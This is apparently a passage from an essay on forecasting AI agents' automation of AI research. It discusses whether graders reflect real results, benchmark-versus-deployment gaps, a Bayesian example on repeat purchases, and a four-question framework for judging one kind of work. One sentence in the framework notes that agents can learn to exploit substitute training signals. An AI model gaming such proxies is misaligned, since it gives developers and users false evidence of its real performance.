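Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes a middle position. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Small errors in estimating how quickly growth is accelerating can shift such dates substantially, so he advises against any plan that works only if the critical events happen in 2027, or only if they happen later.

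### Can a grader judge AI research?

Much of the disagreement depends on whether a good score means a good result in AI research. Lifland and colleagues extend the trend in Anthropic's automation figures and forecast a superhuman researcher in late 2027. Narayanan expects no sudden change even if AI does every task that people can specify, because the work of connecting those tasks would remain.

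Researchers can reliably grade some AI research. If an agent makes a training program run faster without changing its output, the improvement is real. Researchers can also train a small model with a new method and measure whether it learns more from the same amount of computing, although a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. AI companies also use their own agents every day, so they find out quickly when the agents' work is poor.

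No comparable grader exists for choosing which questions to study or for designing a test that measures the right thing. Kinniment et al. and Epoch AI both found that models were weaker at this kind of work.

This matters because a small share of slow work can limit the overall speed-up. If AI does 80% of a researcher's work instantly and the other 20% takes as long as before, the researcher becomes only five times faster. For a tenfold speed-up, the slow share can be at most 10%. So if Cotra's figure is correct, agents must already be saving time on judgement as well as on code. Kwa's lower estimate, that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, used figures from the second quarter of 2026, and others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

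*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. It looks at the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes 80% of the time. Lengths extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those in Google's. If the extrapolation gave 40 hours, the OpenAI data would give a little over an hour.

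A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings. If task lengths in real work doubled every four months, they would catch up in about 20 months. The more serious finding is that task lengths at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, so the gap was widening. Naam's comparison bears more on the older forecasts based on task length than on the November update, which relies mainly on the measured pace of progress at Anthropic.

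METR's published estimate of that pace has a weakness, because it uses a version of an index that combines benchmark results, and developers select and train models partly to do well on benchmarks. A better check is a test that nobody has used to choose the models, like the second simulator in Ligot and Birattari's swarm experiments. Epoch AI's own office work comes close to such a test. Claude Fable's gain on it in November suggests that at least some of the recent progress carries over to real work, although the model still fell short of Epoch's employees.

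Scores therefore match results well for the engineering side of AI research, but it is doubtful that they do for the rest. This is a reason to forecast a superhuman AI researcher later than the extrapolations do, and to allow for a wide range of dates, but not to add twenty years. Robots trained in simulation made little practical progress for two decades and then improved enormously within a few years, so their history doesn't support a confident prediction of slow progress either.

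### Updating on paid use

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should move someone who starts from the robot record. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a forecaster thinks that 70% of fields with strong test results stall, meaning that ten years later almost nobody depends on their systems. The odds of a stall are 70 to 30, or about 2.33. The forecaster then learns something new and multiplies:

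new odds of a stall = old odds × P(evidence if the field stalls) / P(evidence if it does not)

Evidence moves the odds only if it is much more likely in one case than in the other.

| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if the field stalls | Chance if it does not | Revised chance of a stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| An impressive demonstration | 90% | 95% | 69% |
| A year of rapidly growing revenue | 40% | 80% | 54% |
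| Most customers pay for a second year to have the same work done | 10% | 60% | 28% |

Impressive demonstrations of AI agents should hardly change a forecast, because fields that stall also produce them, and evolutionary robotics produced many. Growing revenue is better evidence, but some of it may come from customers who are only trying the product. Repeat purchases are better still, because those customers have seen the agent's failures and decided that its work is worth the money despite them.

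The forecaster can't multiply all three rows of the table together, because they overlap. Customers who renew also contribute to the growing revenue, so multiplying both in full would count them twice.

People with different reference classes will still disagree after seeing the same evidence. If they learn that customers pay again, someone who began at 50% should drop to 14%, while someone who began at 90% should drop only to 60%. The gap between them grows from 40 percentage points to 46. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would bring them to about 3% and 20%.

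Repeat payment is evidence only about whether a field will stall. If companies keep paying for coding agents, those agents are useful, but that is weak evidence about whether bookkeeping agents are useful and even weaker evidence about whether AI will surpass the best researchers next year.

### Forecasting one kind of work

A forecast for AI agents in general averages over jobs that have little in common, so it is easier to take one kind of work and ask four questions about it.

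1. **Is the grader the real judge?** For a formal proof, it is. For a market analysis, the grader may be another model, while the real judge is a client who acts on the advice. The further apart the two are, the more a forecaster should discount test scores.

2. **How fast do real outcomes return to training?** A developer can learn within minutes that a program crashes. It may take years to learn that a contract had a bad clause or that a research programme was a dead end, and by then the model that produced it is long out of date. Slow outcomes force developers to train on substitutes, which agents can learn to exploit.

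3. **What does a failure cost?** If each success saves an amount s and each unnoticed failure costs c, running the agent without checks pays only when its failure rate is below s / (s + c). An agent that saves $50 per job can fail up to 5% of the time if a failure costs $950. If a failure costs $49,950, it can fail only once in a thousand jobs. Cheap checking relaxes this limit, so work that people can check quickly will change sooner.

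4. **Who chose the evidence?** Results on tasks that a customer set are better than results on tasks that the developer picked. Evidence that outsiders can't inspect deserves less weight, even when the people who saw it are trustworthy.

Three examples show how the answers can differ:

| | Proving a formal theorem | Fixing bugs in a company's software | Choosing a research direction |
|---|---|---|---|
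| Real judge | The proof checker, once people agree on the statement | Users and maintainers, with tests as a partial substitute | Other researchers, years later |
| Return of outcomes | Seconds to hours | Minutes for crashes, months for maintenance problems | Years |
| Cost of a failure | Some computing time | From a few minutes' repair to a serious breakdown | Months of work on the wrong question |
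| Best available evidence | Proofs that anyone can check | Accepted changes and repeat customers | Experts' opinions and few completed cases |
| Weight for the robot record | Very little | Some, mainly for work without supervision | Considerable |

The forecaster can then choose a reference class for which the answers are similar, which is likely to be more useful than one that only involves the same technology. For unsupervised bug fixing, that might be earlier tools that changed code automatically, such as GenProg. The forecast should name an observable result and give both an earliest and a latest date. For example, a forecaster might say that a particular company will release most of its agents' bug fixes without human review no earlier than mid-2027 and no later than 2030. Because it includes a latest date, this forecast would be wrong if the change came too late or never happened, as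 well as if it came too early.
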